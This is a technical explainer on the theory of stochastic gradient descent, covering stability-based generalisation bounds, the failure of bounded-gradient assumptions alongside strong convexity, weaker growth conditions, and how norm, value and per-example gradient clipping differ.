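Stability limits the generalisation gap, the expected difference between the empirical risk and the expected risk. Suppose a second model is trained with a fresh draw z′ in place of training example zᵢ. Its loss on z′ is a training loss and equals, on average, the original model's loss on zᵢ. The original model was not trained on z′, so its average loss on z′ is its expected risk. The gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on z′. Their training sets differ in one example, so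 this difference is at most ε by the definition of stability.

Bousquet and Elisseeff used uniform stability to study exact minimisers of regularised losses. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) applied it to SGD, which usually stops before reaching a minimiser.

### The proof for smooth convex losses

Suppose every example's loss is convex, β-smooth and G-Lipschitz, and every step size is at most 2/β. We run SGD on S and S′ from the same starting point, using the same randomly chosen dataset positions. Let δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖₂ be the distance between the two models.

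With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws an example that both datasets share, and both models take a step on the same loss. This step never moves the models further apart. In one dimension, it multiplies the distance between them by |1 − ηₜk|, where k is the average curvature of the loss between the two models. Since k lies between 0 and β, and ηₜ is at most 2/β, this factor is at most 1.

With probability 1/n, SGD draws the differing example. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but each model moves by at most ηₜG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηₜG. Combining the two cases gives

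E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηₜG/n

The models start at the same point, so after T steps their expected distance is at most (2G/n)·Σηₜ. The Lipschitz condition then converts distance into loss: on any test example, the two losses differ by at most G times the distance. SGD is therefore uniformly stable with

ε ≤ (2G²/n)·Σηₜ

The first G limits the size of the training steps taken on the differing example, while the second limits the slope of the loss between the two trained models on any example. Clipping directly limits only the first, although Hardt and colleagues remark that clipping bounds the Lipschitz constant in their theorems.

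With n = T = 50,000 and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02·G². For a loss between 0 and 1, G = 1 gives a useful bound of 0.02, but G = 10 gives a bound of 2, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. Ten passes instead of one would raise both bounds tenfold.

With strong convexity, the stability bound no longer depends on the number of steps. Each step on a shared example brings the two models closer, and the bound becomes 2G²/(μn) for a small enough constant step size. Because strongly convex losses have unbounded gradients on the whole space, Hardt and colleagues keep the parameters in a ball. If the original loss is nonnegative and equals 1 at w = 0, adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖₂² puts the minimiser within √(2/μ) of the origin, so a ball of that radius is large enough. For μ = 0.01, the radius is about 14, and the penalty adds at most 0.14 to the gradient norm. If the original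 gradient bound is 1, G becomes 1.14, and the stability bound for 50,000 examples is about 0.005.

### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the models by up to 1 + βηₜ. Over a run, these factors can compound, and their product is bounded by exp(βΣηₜ). With β = 100 and 50,000 steps of size 0.01, this bound is e^50,000.

Hardt and colleagues control the growth with step sizes of at most c/t, and they use the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first draws the differing example. Until then the two models are identical, and by the time they separate, the steps are already small. For a loss between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is

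ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

With β = 100, c = 0.01, G = 10 and n = T = 50,000, the guarantee comes to about 0.013. It is this good largely because so little training takes place. The step sizes add up to only 0.11, compared with 500 for a constant step size of 0.01. With gradients of norm at most 10, the parameters can't move further than about 1.1 in the entire run.

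### How tight the bounds are

For convex losses, a one-parameter example reaches the bound exactly. Let the shared examples have zero loss everywhere, and let the differing example have loss Gw in S and −Gw in S′. Each time SGD draws the differing example, w decreases by ηG in the model trained on S and increases by ηG in the model trained on S′. The expected number of draws is T/n, so the models end up 2GηT/n apart on average, and their expected losses on that example differ by 2G²ηT/n. No proof can therefore improve the bound, including its G² factor, from these assumptions alone.

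Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, prove lower bounds with more elaborate constructions. For smooth convex losses, they construct a pair of datasets for which ε is at least (G/2n)·Σηₜ, which matches the upper bound in n and in the step sizes. For strongly convex losses, they show that the 1/n rate is the best possible. These results concern the worst pair of datasets, so they do not imply that typical generalisation gaps are as large. Zhang and colleagues note that performance on new data does not usually deteriorate with more training steps in the way the convex bound allows.

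In the non-convex case, with step sizes a/(βt) and a random ordering of the data that SGD repeats on each pass, they improve the upper bound to 2G²Tᵃ/n¹⁺ᵃ for T > n and prove a lower bound of the same order in T and n. For constant step sizes, they construct a smooth non-convex loss on which ε grows exponentially with T. The gradients of this loss can't have a fixed bound, because if every gradient had norm at most G, each model would stay within GΣηₜ of the start and ε could never exceed 2G²Σηₜ. However, that limit does not shrink as n grows.

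### Replacing G with the training loss

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lei and Ying (2020) removed the assumption that gradients are bounded by a constant G for smooth, nonnegative convex losses. They point out that G can be prohibitively large for deep networks. An earlier analysis by Kuzborskij and Lampert had replaced only one factor of G with a bound on the gradient noise.

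On-average model stability measures the squared distance between the models trained before and after one example is replaced with a fresh draw. The measure, written Δ² here, averages this squared distance over all n positions of the replaced example, over datasets drawn from the data distribution, and over the algorithm's random choices. Uniform stability, by contrast, covers every pair of datasets that differ in one example.

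The proof relies on the earlier inequality for smooth losses, which for a nonnegative loss gives ‖∇ℓ(w)‖₂² ≤ 2βℓ(w). For step sizes up to 2/β, the average distance between the models is then at most

(2/n)·Σηₜ E√(2βF(wₜ))

where F is the empirical risk. This is the earlier distance bound with √(2βF(wₜ)) in place of G. Smoothness also replaces the second G, and the generalisation gap is at most

βΔ²/2 + Δ√(2β E F(w_T))

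where w_T is the final model. A run that reaches a low training loss quickly therefore gets a better guarantee, while G stays the same however well the training goes.

For logistic regression with feature vectors of norm up to 10, G = 10 and β = 25. In the example with 50,000 data points, 50,000 steps and step size 0.01, the uniform bound is 2, although a model with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69. Lei and Ying's bound on Δ² for T = n is (16eβ/n)·Σηₜ² E F(wₜ). If the average training loss over the run and the final training loss are both 0.1, this limits the generalisation gap to about 0.37. If both are 0.01, the limit is about 0.037. The limit of 0.37 is weak because it exceeds the training loss, but both limits are much smaller than 2.

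The difference also affects the rate. When some model has zero expected risk, the uniform analysis bounds the excess risk by 2G²Σηₜ/n plus a term proportional to 1/Σηₜ. The bound is smallest when Σηₜ is proportional to √n, which gives a rate of 1/√n. Lei and Ying obtain a rate of 1/n in this case, with a constant step size and a number of steps proportional to n. They also cover non-smooth losses such as the hinge loss, for which they need about n² steps to reach 1/√n.

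This notion of stability averages over positions and datasets, which can hide one very influential example, so it cannot support a privacy guarantee for each person. The version without G also still requires smoothness. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) uses the same inequality for SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. For problems that minimise over one set of parameters and maximise over another, *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) replaces G with a bound on the gradients' second moment, but it also assumes smoothness.

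### Homogeneous networks without a Lipschitz loss

Lei and Ying's recursion extends to non-convex losses, but the expansion factor returns and the distance can again grow exponentially. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by cᴴ. A stack of H ordinary layers with no bias terms and activations such as max(0, x) is one such network, and normalised layers can be added without changing H.

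Scaling the weights does not change the sign of the output, so a two-class prediction depends only on the direction w/‖w‖₂. Ma and colleagues measure the generalisation gap at this direction. A step of size η on the weights acts on the direction like a step of size η‖w‖₂ᴴ⁻². With H = 3 and weights shrinking as 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t act like steps of order 1/t, the size required by the non-convex stability proof. In their experiment on the image dataset CIFAR-10, a network learned faster and reached higher accuracy with 1/√t steps than with 1/t steps.

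Their theorem without a Lipschitz constant has several conditions:

- H must exceed 2, and the loss on the unit sphere must be bounded and β-smooth. The usual activation max(0, x) has a kink, but its square can satisfy the smoothness condition.
- Label noise must make a zero expected loss on the sphere impossible, and the training loss there must stay above half the lowest achievable expected loss throughout the run. This keeps the weights shrinking.
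- The step sizes must come from a particular family that depends on the weight norm.

These conditions bound the loss and its curvature on the sphere, which also bounds its slope there. The theorem removes only the need to know G. Away from the sphere, gradients still grow without limit as the weights grow.

The guarantee is also numerically weak. For T = n, its main factor is n^(−2/(m+3)), where m grows with β and with the ratio of the largest loss on the sphere to the lowest achievable expected loss. In a two-parameter example that Ma and colleagues use to illustrate their conditions, m is at least 45. With m = 45 and 50,000 examples, the factor is about 0.64, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would take about 10²⁴ examples.

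### Clipped training with added noise

Analyses of clipped training can use the threshold C to limit how far each step moves the parameters, but this limit alone gives only weak guarantees. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) bounds the difference between the gradients of two models trained with clipping by 2βC√(T/n)·Σηₜ. Neither model can move further than CΣηₜ during training, so smoothness alone gives a bound of 2βCΣηₜ, and the theorem does not improve on this after one full pass over the data (T = n). *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping* (2023) obtains a rate of √(d/n), which exceeds 1 whenever the d parameters outnumber the n examples. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) assumes only that the loss is bounded, or has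 similarly light tails, for its bounds on clipped SGD.

Adding noise allows a different argument. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ge, Huang and Wu, 2026) studies an algorithm that clips each example's gradient to norm C, averages over a batch, takes a step, and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2ηs to every parameter, where s sets the noise level. The trained weights are then random even for a fixed dataset, so they have a distribution Q.

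A PAC-Bayes bound compares Q with a reference distribution P chosen without looking at the data. The statistical part of the bound is the relative entropy of Q from P, divided by n. Ge and colleagues take P to be the output distribution of a run with the same noise but no gradients. At each step, the two processes differ only in the mean of a Gaussian. The clipped average gradient ĝ shifts this mean by η‖ĝ‖₂. The relative entropy for that step is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, η‖ĝ‖₂²/(4s), and the total relative entropy is at most the expected sum of these terms.

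Because the sum contains the clipped gradients, the proof needs no bound on the raw ones. The bias that clipping introduces doesn't affect the proof either, since the sum and Q both describe the algorithm with clipping. The bias can still affect how low the training loss gets, but Ge and colleagues assume that this optimisation error is small and do not analyse it. They also assume that the variance of a model's excess loss is at most proportional to its excess risk, and that the clipped gradients shrink fast enough for a version of the sum to grow only slowly with n. Under these conditions, suitably sized networks attain the best possible rate for smooth regression functions, up to logarithmic factors.

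The relative entropy can be large with their settings for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 299,306 parameters on 3,000 images, with C = 5, an initial step size of 0.001 and, in one case, s ≈ 2.08 × 10⁻⁵. If the first average gradient has norm 5, that step contributes 0.001 × 25/(4 × 2.08 × 10⁻⁵), or about 300, which is 0.1 after division by n. Ten such steps would bring the term to 1, the full range of a loss between 0 and 1. Over 100 passes with their batch size and decaying step sizes, the term would stay below 1 only if the average gradient's typical norm were below about 0.28. The trained network nevertheless classified 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent without the added noise.

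### Real networks

None of these analyses gives a non-vacuous numerical guarantee for a real deep network. The convex bounds can be informative for models such as logistic regression, but they do not apply to deep networks. The non-convex bounds require very small step sizes, special conditions or constants that nobody has evaluated.

Hardt and colleagues tested how far the theory is from practice by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. They used three image datasets, including ImageNet, and a language-modelling dataset. The distance between the paired networks grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so they concluded that their bounds are pessimistic.

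Several qualitative predictions held up better. Halving the step size typically cut the generalisation gap roughly in half, and the gap often rose and fell with the distance between the paired networks. On ImageNet, the networks diverged considerably less when the differing example came at the end of each pass than at the beginning, consistent with the argument that an example has less effect when it is first encountered later.

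## Where the assumption fails and what can replace it

Many analyses of SGD have assumed both a strongly convex loss and bounded gradients, because together they give the fast 1/T rate. No loss has both properties on the whole parameter space. Several weaker conditions give the same rates for losses people use in practice, but most of them assume smoothness instead.

### The clash with strong convexity

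Nguyen and colleagues derive the contradiction from two inequalities. Let F be μ-strongly convex with minimiser w*, and suppose E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² ≤ G² for every w. Strong convexity makes the gradient large wherever the loss is high: 2μ(F(w) − F(w*)) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖₂². The squared norm of the full gradient is at most G², so the loss has a ceiling:

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ G²/(2μ) for every w

(The paper writes σ² for G².) But strong convexity also makes the loss grow at least quadratically:

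F(w) − F(w*) ≥ (μ/2)‖w − w*‖₂²

The paper mistakenly prints μ instead of μ/2 here, but this does not affect the argument. The two inequalities can both hold only within a distance G/μ of the minimiser. With μ = 0.1 and G = 5, the upper bound on how far the loss can rise above its minimum is 125. The lower bound reaches 125 at distance 50 and 500 at distance 100.

No loss has both properties everywhere, so a theorem that assumes them is true but never applies. Garrigos and Gower prove the same incompatibility for losses with kinks. The incompatibility affected the theory of Hogwild!, a version of SGD in which several processors update shared parameters without waiting for one another, because earlier analyses assumed both properties. Those analyses also chose a step size that depended on the gradient bound G, which users rarely know.

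In Nguyen and colleagues' example of the problem, the loss is w²/2 or w with equal probability. The average loss, w²/4 + w/2, is strongly convex with μ = 1/2 and has its minimum at w = −1. The per-example gradients are w and 1, so the expected squared gradient is (w² + 1)/2. This is 1 at the minimum but about 5,000 at w = −100, which an unlucky run can reach.

### Keeping the parameters in a bounded region

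The usual defence is to confine the parameters to a ball that contains the minimiser and to assume bounded gradients only there. This is sound. Garrigos and Gower prove that if SGD projects back onto the ball after each step, and the step size η is below 1/μ, then

E‖w_T − w*‖₂² ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵀR² + ηG²/μ

where the exponent is the number of steps T, and R is again the starting distance. The theorem does not cover a run that omits the projection, and the user must know a suitable radius beforehand.

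A more serious weakness is that G is now set by the gradient at the edge of the ball, where a successful run spends little time. Consider one-dimensional least squares with the loss ½(w − 1)² on the interval from −1,000 to 1,000. The gradient is w − 1, so G = 1,001, although the gradient is only 0.01 at w = 1.01. With a step size of 0.01, the last term of the guarantee is about 10,020, which allows a typical distance of 100 from the solution at w = 1. But each step actually shrinks the distance by 1 per cent, so the run converges to the solution.

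Under Garrigos and Gower's formula, guaranteeing an expected squared distance of 0.01 takes a step size of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and about four billion steps. A step size of 0.01 reaches the same expected squared distance in about 920 steps, even starting from the far end of the interval.

The gap remains when the labels are noisy. Suppose the labels are 0 and 2 with equal probability, so the average loss has the same minimiser as before. With a step size of 0.01, the expected squared distance settles near 0.005, while the last term of the guarantee is about 10,040, or two million times as large.

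The defence works much better when a small radius is available. In the earlier example of logistic regression with a squared penalty, the ball had radius 14 and raised G only from 1 to 1.14.

A different choice of step size can keep the run in a small region without projection. Garrigos and Gower analyse the stochastic Polyak step size, which for convex losses is

ηₜ = max(0, ℓᵢ(wₜ) − ℓᵢ(w*)) / ‖gᵢ(wₜ)‖₂²

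where ℓᵢ is the loss on the example drawn. With this choice, no step increases the distance to w*. The guarantee is again RG/√T, but G only has to cover the ball of radius R around w*. For the loss ½(w − 1)² and a start at w = 11, that means G = 10 instead of 1,001. The price is that the algorithm needs every example's loss at the minimiser. This is easy if the model can fit all the data with zero loss, and usually impossible otherwise.

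### Deep networks

In deep networks, the weights of different layers multiply one another, so gradients can grow faster than the weights. The smallest example is a network with two weights, u and v, that predicts uvx. For x = 1 and label 1, its loss is ½(uv − 1)², and its gradient has norm |uv − 1|·√(u² + v²). Increasing the weights tenfold, from u = v = 10 to u = v = 100, increases the norm roughly a thousandfold, from about 1,400 to about 1.4 million.

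Smoothness fails as well. At u = 100 and v = 0.01, the loss and the gradient are both zero, but the largest curvature is u² + v², or about 10,000. It grows without bound further along the curve uv = 1. On the whole space, this loss therefore has neither a gradient bound G nor a smoothness constant β. It also violates (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which lets curvature grow only where the gradient does.

Bounding the weights also bounds the gradient, but only loosely. Suppose the activation function is max(0, z), and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in the network's output. By the chain rule, the norm of the gradient for one layer's weights is then at most the input's norm ‖x‖₂ times the product of the other layers' stretching factors, where a layer's stretching factor is the most its weight matrix can multiply a vector's length. If ‖x‖₂ = 1 and the network has 20 layers, each with a stretching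 factor of 2, the bound is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. The true gradient reaches this size only if the directions that the layers stretch most line up.

The activation max(0, x) also has a kink, so Garrigos and Gower class the losses of networks that use it as nonsmooth. Theorems for smooth losses therefore describe these networks only approximately, whether or not the theorems assume bounded gradients.

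### Letting the bound grow

For a β-smooth loss, one step of SGD changes the expected loss as follows:

E F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ F(wₜ) − η‖∇F(wₜ)‖₂² + (βη²/2) E‖gᵢ(wₜ)‖₂²

A uniform bound replaces the last expectation by G². But the last term may grow, as long as the progress in the middle term grows with it. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, assume E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² ≤ M‖∇F(w)‖₂² + N. If the step size is at most 1/(βM), the part with M uses up at most half the progress:

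E F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ F(wₜ) − (η/2)‖∇F(wₜ)‖₂² + βη²N/2

The table lists this condition, called relaxed growth, with one stronger and two weaker alternatives. For smooth losses that have a minimiser, each condition implies the next. The last column shows the main limit on the step size for a run of T steps, up to constant factors.

| Condition | Bound on E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² | Limit on the step size |
|---|---|---|
| Strong growth | ρ‖∇F(w)‖₂² | 1/(ρβ) |
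| Relaxed growth | M‖∇F(w)‖₂² + N | 1/(βM) |
| Expected smoothness | 2A(F(w) − inf F) + M‖∇F(w)‖₂² + N | 1/(βM) and, without convexity, 1/√(βAT) |
| Growth with distance | b²‖w − w₁‖₂² + N | 1/(b√T) |

A uniform bound is the special case of relaxed growth with M = 0 and N = G².

### Models that fit all the data

Strong growth has no constant term, so wherever the full gradient is zero, every example's gradient must be zero too. This is plausible only for models that can fit every training example. The gradient noise then shrinks as SGD approaches a solution, so SGD can keep a constant step size. Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2018), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, prove that for smooth losses, convex or not, the smallest expected squared gradient in T steps is at most 2ρβ(F(w₁) − inf F)/T. Under bounded noise, the usual rate is 1/√T. They apply the theorem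 to networks with smooth sigmoid activations, assuming that these networks satisfy strong growth.

The constant ρ can be very large. For a squared version of the hinge loss, on data that a linear classifier separates with margin τ, Vaswani and colleagues prove strong growth with ρ = c/τ², where c is the number of distinct feature vectors. With 8,000 distinct vectors and a margin of 0.1, ρ is 800,000. In experiments on 8,000 synthetic data points, they set ρ to 1/τ, which would be 10 for this margin, in an accelerated form of SGD, and training was stable and fast. The proven constant is evidently larger than necessary for such data.

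In other cases a large ρ is unavoidable. *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* (2018) computes the expected squared gradient for least squares with Gaussian features. Suppose there are two independent features, with variances 1 and 0.001, and some weight vector predicts every label exactly. When only the second weight is wrong, the expected squared gradient is 1,003 times the squared full gradient, so ρ is at least 1,003 and the step size is at most about 0.001. With constants this large, the guarantee for the accelerated method is worse than the one for plain SGD.

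Vaswani and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² ≤ 2ρβ(F(w) − F(w*)), which bounds the gradients by the excess loss instead. In the Gaussian example it holds with ρ of about 3, so the permitted step size is more than 300 times larger. If the model fits all the data, every smooth convex loss satisfies this condition, and SGD converges at a rate of 1/T with a constant step size.

### Smooth convex losses in general

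When no model fits all the data, a constant has to be added. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if every example's loss is convex and β-smooth, then

E‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² ≤ 4β(F(w) − F(w*)) + 2E‖gᵢ(w*)‖₂²

The proof subtracts from each example's loss its tangent plane at w*. The resulting function is convex and β-smooth, and its minimum is 0, at w*. By the inequality for smooth losses used earlier, its squared gradient, ‖gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(w*)‖₂², is at most 2β times its value. The slopes of the tangent planes average to ∇F(w*) = 0, so averaging over the examples gives E‖gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(w*)‖₂² ≤ 2β(F(w) − F(w*)). The lemma then follows from ‖a‖² ≤ 2‖a − b‖² + 2‖b‖².

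In the example with losses w²/2 and w, β is 1 and the expected squared gradient at the minimum is 1. The lemma's bound is therefore (w + 1)² + 2, which is larger than the true value, (w² + 1)/2, for every w.

Only the noise at the minimiser, σ*² = E‖gᵢ(w*)‖₂², now enters as a constant. In the least-squares example with labels 0 and 2, σ*² is 1. For step sizes below 1/(2β), Garrigos and Gower use a lemma of the same form to replace ηG²/μ with 2ησ*²/μ. With a step size of 0.01, the new term is 0.02, while the bounded-domain argument gives 10,040 and the true value is about 0.005.

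For convex losses without strong convexity, the 1/√T rate survives too. For constant step sizes up to 1/(4β), Garrigos and Gower bound the expected excess loss at the average point by

R²/(ηT) + 2ησ*²

With the best step size, this guarantee is about 2.8·Rσ*/√T, compared with RG/√T before. The constant is larger, but σ* is often much smaller than G. The best step size is allowed only when T is at least 8β²R²/σ*², so for shorter runs the guarantee depends on the step-size limit set by β.

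For strongly convex losses, the 1/T rate also holds without the assumption, but the permitted step size depends on what is assumed instead. If every example's loss is convex, Nguyen and colleagues allow an initial step size of 1/(2β). If only the average loss is convex, their lemma has an extra factor of the condition number, κ = β/μ, and the initial step size falls to 1/(2βκ). Deriving the relaxed growth condition from that weaker lemma gives M = 2κ², so Bottou and colleagues' theorem would allow only 1/(2βκ²). With β = 1 and κ = 100, the three limits are 0.5, 0.005 and 0.00005.

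### Nonconvex losses

Relaxed growth can fail even in one dimension. Khaled and Richtárik take a loss that equals w²/2 near zero and |w| − ½ beyond distance 1, with stochastic gradients F′(w) + √|w| and F′(w) − √|w|, each with probability one half. At w = 10,000, the full gradient is 1 but the expected squared gradient is 10,001. The expected squared gradient keeps growing with |w| while the full gradient stays at size 1, so no M and N work for all w. However, the loss grows at the same rate as the expected squared gradient, which never exceeds F(w) + 2.

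Their expected smoothness condition allows for this by adding a multiple of the excess loss. They adapted it from a convex version that Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019) used in *SGD*. It is useful mainly because it needs no separate verification in ordinary training. If every example's loss is β-smooth and bounded below, whether or not it is convex, then ‖gᵢ(w)‖₂² is at most 2β times that example's excess loss, and averaging gives the condition with A = β, M = 0 and a constant N.

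Khaled and Richtárik tested both conditions by running 500 steps of SGD on logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty, using a dataset of 32,561 examples, and fitting each condition to the measured gradient norms. Expected smoothness fit modestly better on this one problem, with a mean squared error of 0.41 compared with 0.57 for relaxed growth.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2019) had already removed the bounded-gradient assumption for nonnegative smooth losses. It covers kernel models, whose predictions are linear in the parameters, with losses that need not be convex. By the smoothness inequality, each step multiplies the expected loss by at most 1 + β²ηₜ². If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the product of these factors stays finite, so the expected loss stays bounded throughout the run, and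 so do the expected squared gradients.

The smallest expected squared gradient then falls as 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Lei and colleagues also recover the 1/T rate under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇F(w)‖₂² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F(w*)), which some nonconvex losses satisfy. An earlier proof of that rate required bounded gradients. Without that assumption, the constant in the bound can contain exp(β²Σηₜ²), which is large unless the step sizes are small compared with 1/β.

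Khaled and Richtárik remove the logarithmic factor and obtain the best possible rate for SGD on smooth nonconvex losses. Their bound contains the factor (1 + βAη²)ᵀ. With β = A = 1 and 10,000 steps, this factor is about 2.7 for a step size of 0.01 but about 10⁴³ for 0.1. To keep it bounded, the step size has to shrink as 1/√T even if the noise is small. These guarantees bound only the gradient, so a run that satisfies them may still end near a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

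### Nonsmooth losses and single examples

Without smoothness, a low loss no longer implies a small gradient. The gradient of 5|w| has magnitude 5 however close w is to zero, so the squared-gradient term in the convergence proof does not shrink and must be bounded another way. For the hinge loss, bounded features provide that bound. Adding a squared penalty makes the gradient grow linearly with w, so the loss still satisfies the last condition in the table, growth with distance.

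This condition is weaker than expected smoothness. One example is F(w) = ¼(w₁ − w₂)², where w₁ and w₂ are here the two parameters, with the gradient estimated as either (w₁, −w₁) or (−w₂, w₂) with equal probability. The two estimates average to the full gradient. When both parameters equal 100, the loss and the full gradient are zero, but the squared norm of either estimate is 20,000. Alacaoglu and colleagues give a family of such examples.

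Growth with distance still suffices for the 1/√T rate on convex losses, smooth or not, if the algorithm changes slightly. Alacaoglu and colleagues build on a method by Neu and Okolo, which pulls each step a little towards the starting point:

wₜ₊₁ = (1/T)w₁ + (1 − 1/T)wₜ − ηgᵢ(wₜ), with η = 1/(b√T)

With this step size, the growing part of the squared gradient adds η²b²‖wₜ − w₁‖₂² = ‖wₜ − w₁‖₂²/T to the error. The pull, which has weight 1/T, offsets this term. The user must know b but not N. In Alacaoglu and colleagues' own version, the pull and the step size vary over time, and the user does not need to know T in advance.

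All these replacements bound only an average over examples. Uniform stability and the standard privacy proofs for SGD require a bound that holds for every example, although some work on private learning needs only bounds on the gradients' moments. When a loss has no usable G, clipping enforces the per-example bound by changing the algorithm.

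## How clipping works and what it bounds

Clipping replaces any gradient larger than a threshold C with a smaller vector and leaves other gradients unchanged. Several different operations are called clipping, and they can move the parameters in opposite directions on the same batch.

### Norm clipping, value clipping and L1 bounds

Norm clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one number:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖₂)

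Norm clipping limits the L2 norm of the gradient g to at most C and keeps its direction. Value clipping limits the magnitude of each entry to at most C and keeps its sign, so it bounds the L-infinity norm.

For the gradient (1, 10) and threshold C = 1, norm clipping divides both entries by the L2 norm, about 10.05, and gives about (0.10, 0.995). Value clipping gives (1, 1). This turns the gradient by about 39 degrees, so the update moves both parameters equally instead of moving the second ten times as far as the first.

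With many parameters, value clipping can turn the gradient by almost 90 degrees. If one entry out of a million equals 1,000,000 and the rest equal 1, clipping at 1 makes all the entries equal and turns the gradient by 89.9 degrees. The angle is always less than 90 degrees, because every entry keeps its sign and the inner product with the original gradient stays positive. A small enough step against the clipped gradient therefore still lowers the loss from which the gradient was computed.

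Value clipping caps each entry of the gradient, which bounds its L-infinity norm. For a model with d parameters, the L2 norm can be up to √d times larger, so guaranteeing an L2 norm of at most 1 with a million parameters requires a cap of 0.001 on each entry.

Two natural methods enforce an L1 bound. One multiplies the gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖₁), which keeps its direction. The other projects the gradient onto the nearest vector, in L2 distance, whose L1 norm is at most C. If the gradient exceeds the bound, this projection subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every entry, stopping at zero. With C = 1, for example, it subtracts 9 from the entries of (1, 10) and gives (0, 1). The same nearest-point rule gives norm clipping for an L2 bound and value clipping for an L-infinity bound.

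| Rule, with C = 1 | Result for (1, 10) | Turn | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | (0.10, 0.995) | 0° | 1.09 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Value clipping | (1, 1) | 39° | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| L1 rescaling | (0.09, 0.91) | 0° | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| L1 projection | (0, 1) | 6° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Clipping each example or the whole batch

Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has ten examples, one with gradient 100 and nine with gradient −1. The average gradient is 9.1, which batch clipping at C = 1 shrinks to 1. Per-example clipping shrinks the gradient of 100 to 1, and the average is then (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so batch clipping lowers the parameter and per-example clipping raises it.

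Batch clipping decreases the parameter here, which lowers the batch's mean loss because the one large gradient outweighs the other nine. Per-example clipping increases the parameter, as the other nine gradients favor. This helps if the large gradient comes from a wrong label, but hurts if it comes from a rare case that the model ought to learn.

The two methods also differ in how much one example can change the result. If the gradient of 100 becomes −100, the average drops from 9.1 to −10.9, and the batch-clipped gradient goes from +1 to −1, the largest change possible, while the average of the per-example clipped gradients goes only from −0.8 to −1. In general, changing one of n examples changes the average of per-example clipped gradients by at most 2C/n, which is why private training uses per-example clipping. With batch clipping, the change can be as large as 2C regardless of batch size.

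Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* that much of the research on "gradient clipping" is about clipping the averaged gradient, which is a different algorithm from private gradient descent.

### From recurrent networks to language models

Clipping became popular as a remedy for exploding gradients in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at each step. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by another factor for each step back in time. If that factor is 1.1, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Tomáš Mikolov capped each gradient entry separately when training recurrent language models. In 2013, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio described rescaling the whole gradient. *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the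 version now common in language-model training.

That version is batch clipping with a single threshold for the norm of all the model's gradients together. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) lists PaLM and LLaMA among the large language models trained with a fixed threshold. The usual baseline is a threshold of C = 1, which *ZClip* and the paper by Wang and colleagues both use in their comparisons.

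Clipping at a fixed threshold does not prevent all instability. Kumar and colleagues recount that the training loss of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model jumped more than 20 times. Each time, its developers returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches. Replaying the batch that preceded a jump did not reliably reproduce it, so the developers suspected a rare interaction between the data and the state of the optimiser.

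The value of the clipping threshold C matters less with Adam than with plain SGD. If C is so low that every gradient exceeds it, halving C halves every clipped gradient. This halves every step in plain SGD but leaves Adam's steps essentially unchanged, because rescaling all gradients by a constant has almost no effect on them.

Clipping still matters for Adam when it changes the size of one gradient relative to others. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time and is then 100 for one step. With Adam's default settings, the average gradient m rises from 1 to 10.9, and the root of the average squared gradient, √v, rises from 1 to about 3.3. The parameter therefore moves 3.3 times as far as usual. m returns to normal within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. After 50 steps the parameter moves only about a third as far as usual, and after 1,000 steps still less than half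 as far. Clipping the gradient to 1 before it enters the averages prevents both the large step and the small steps that follow.

### Thresholds that follow the gradient

Gradients tend to shrink during training, so a fixed threshold can become too loose. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the typical norm falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A gradient of norm 0.9 is then 4.5 times the typical size, but a threshold of 1 does not clip it.

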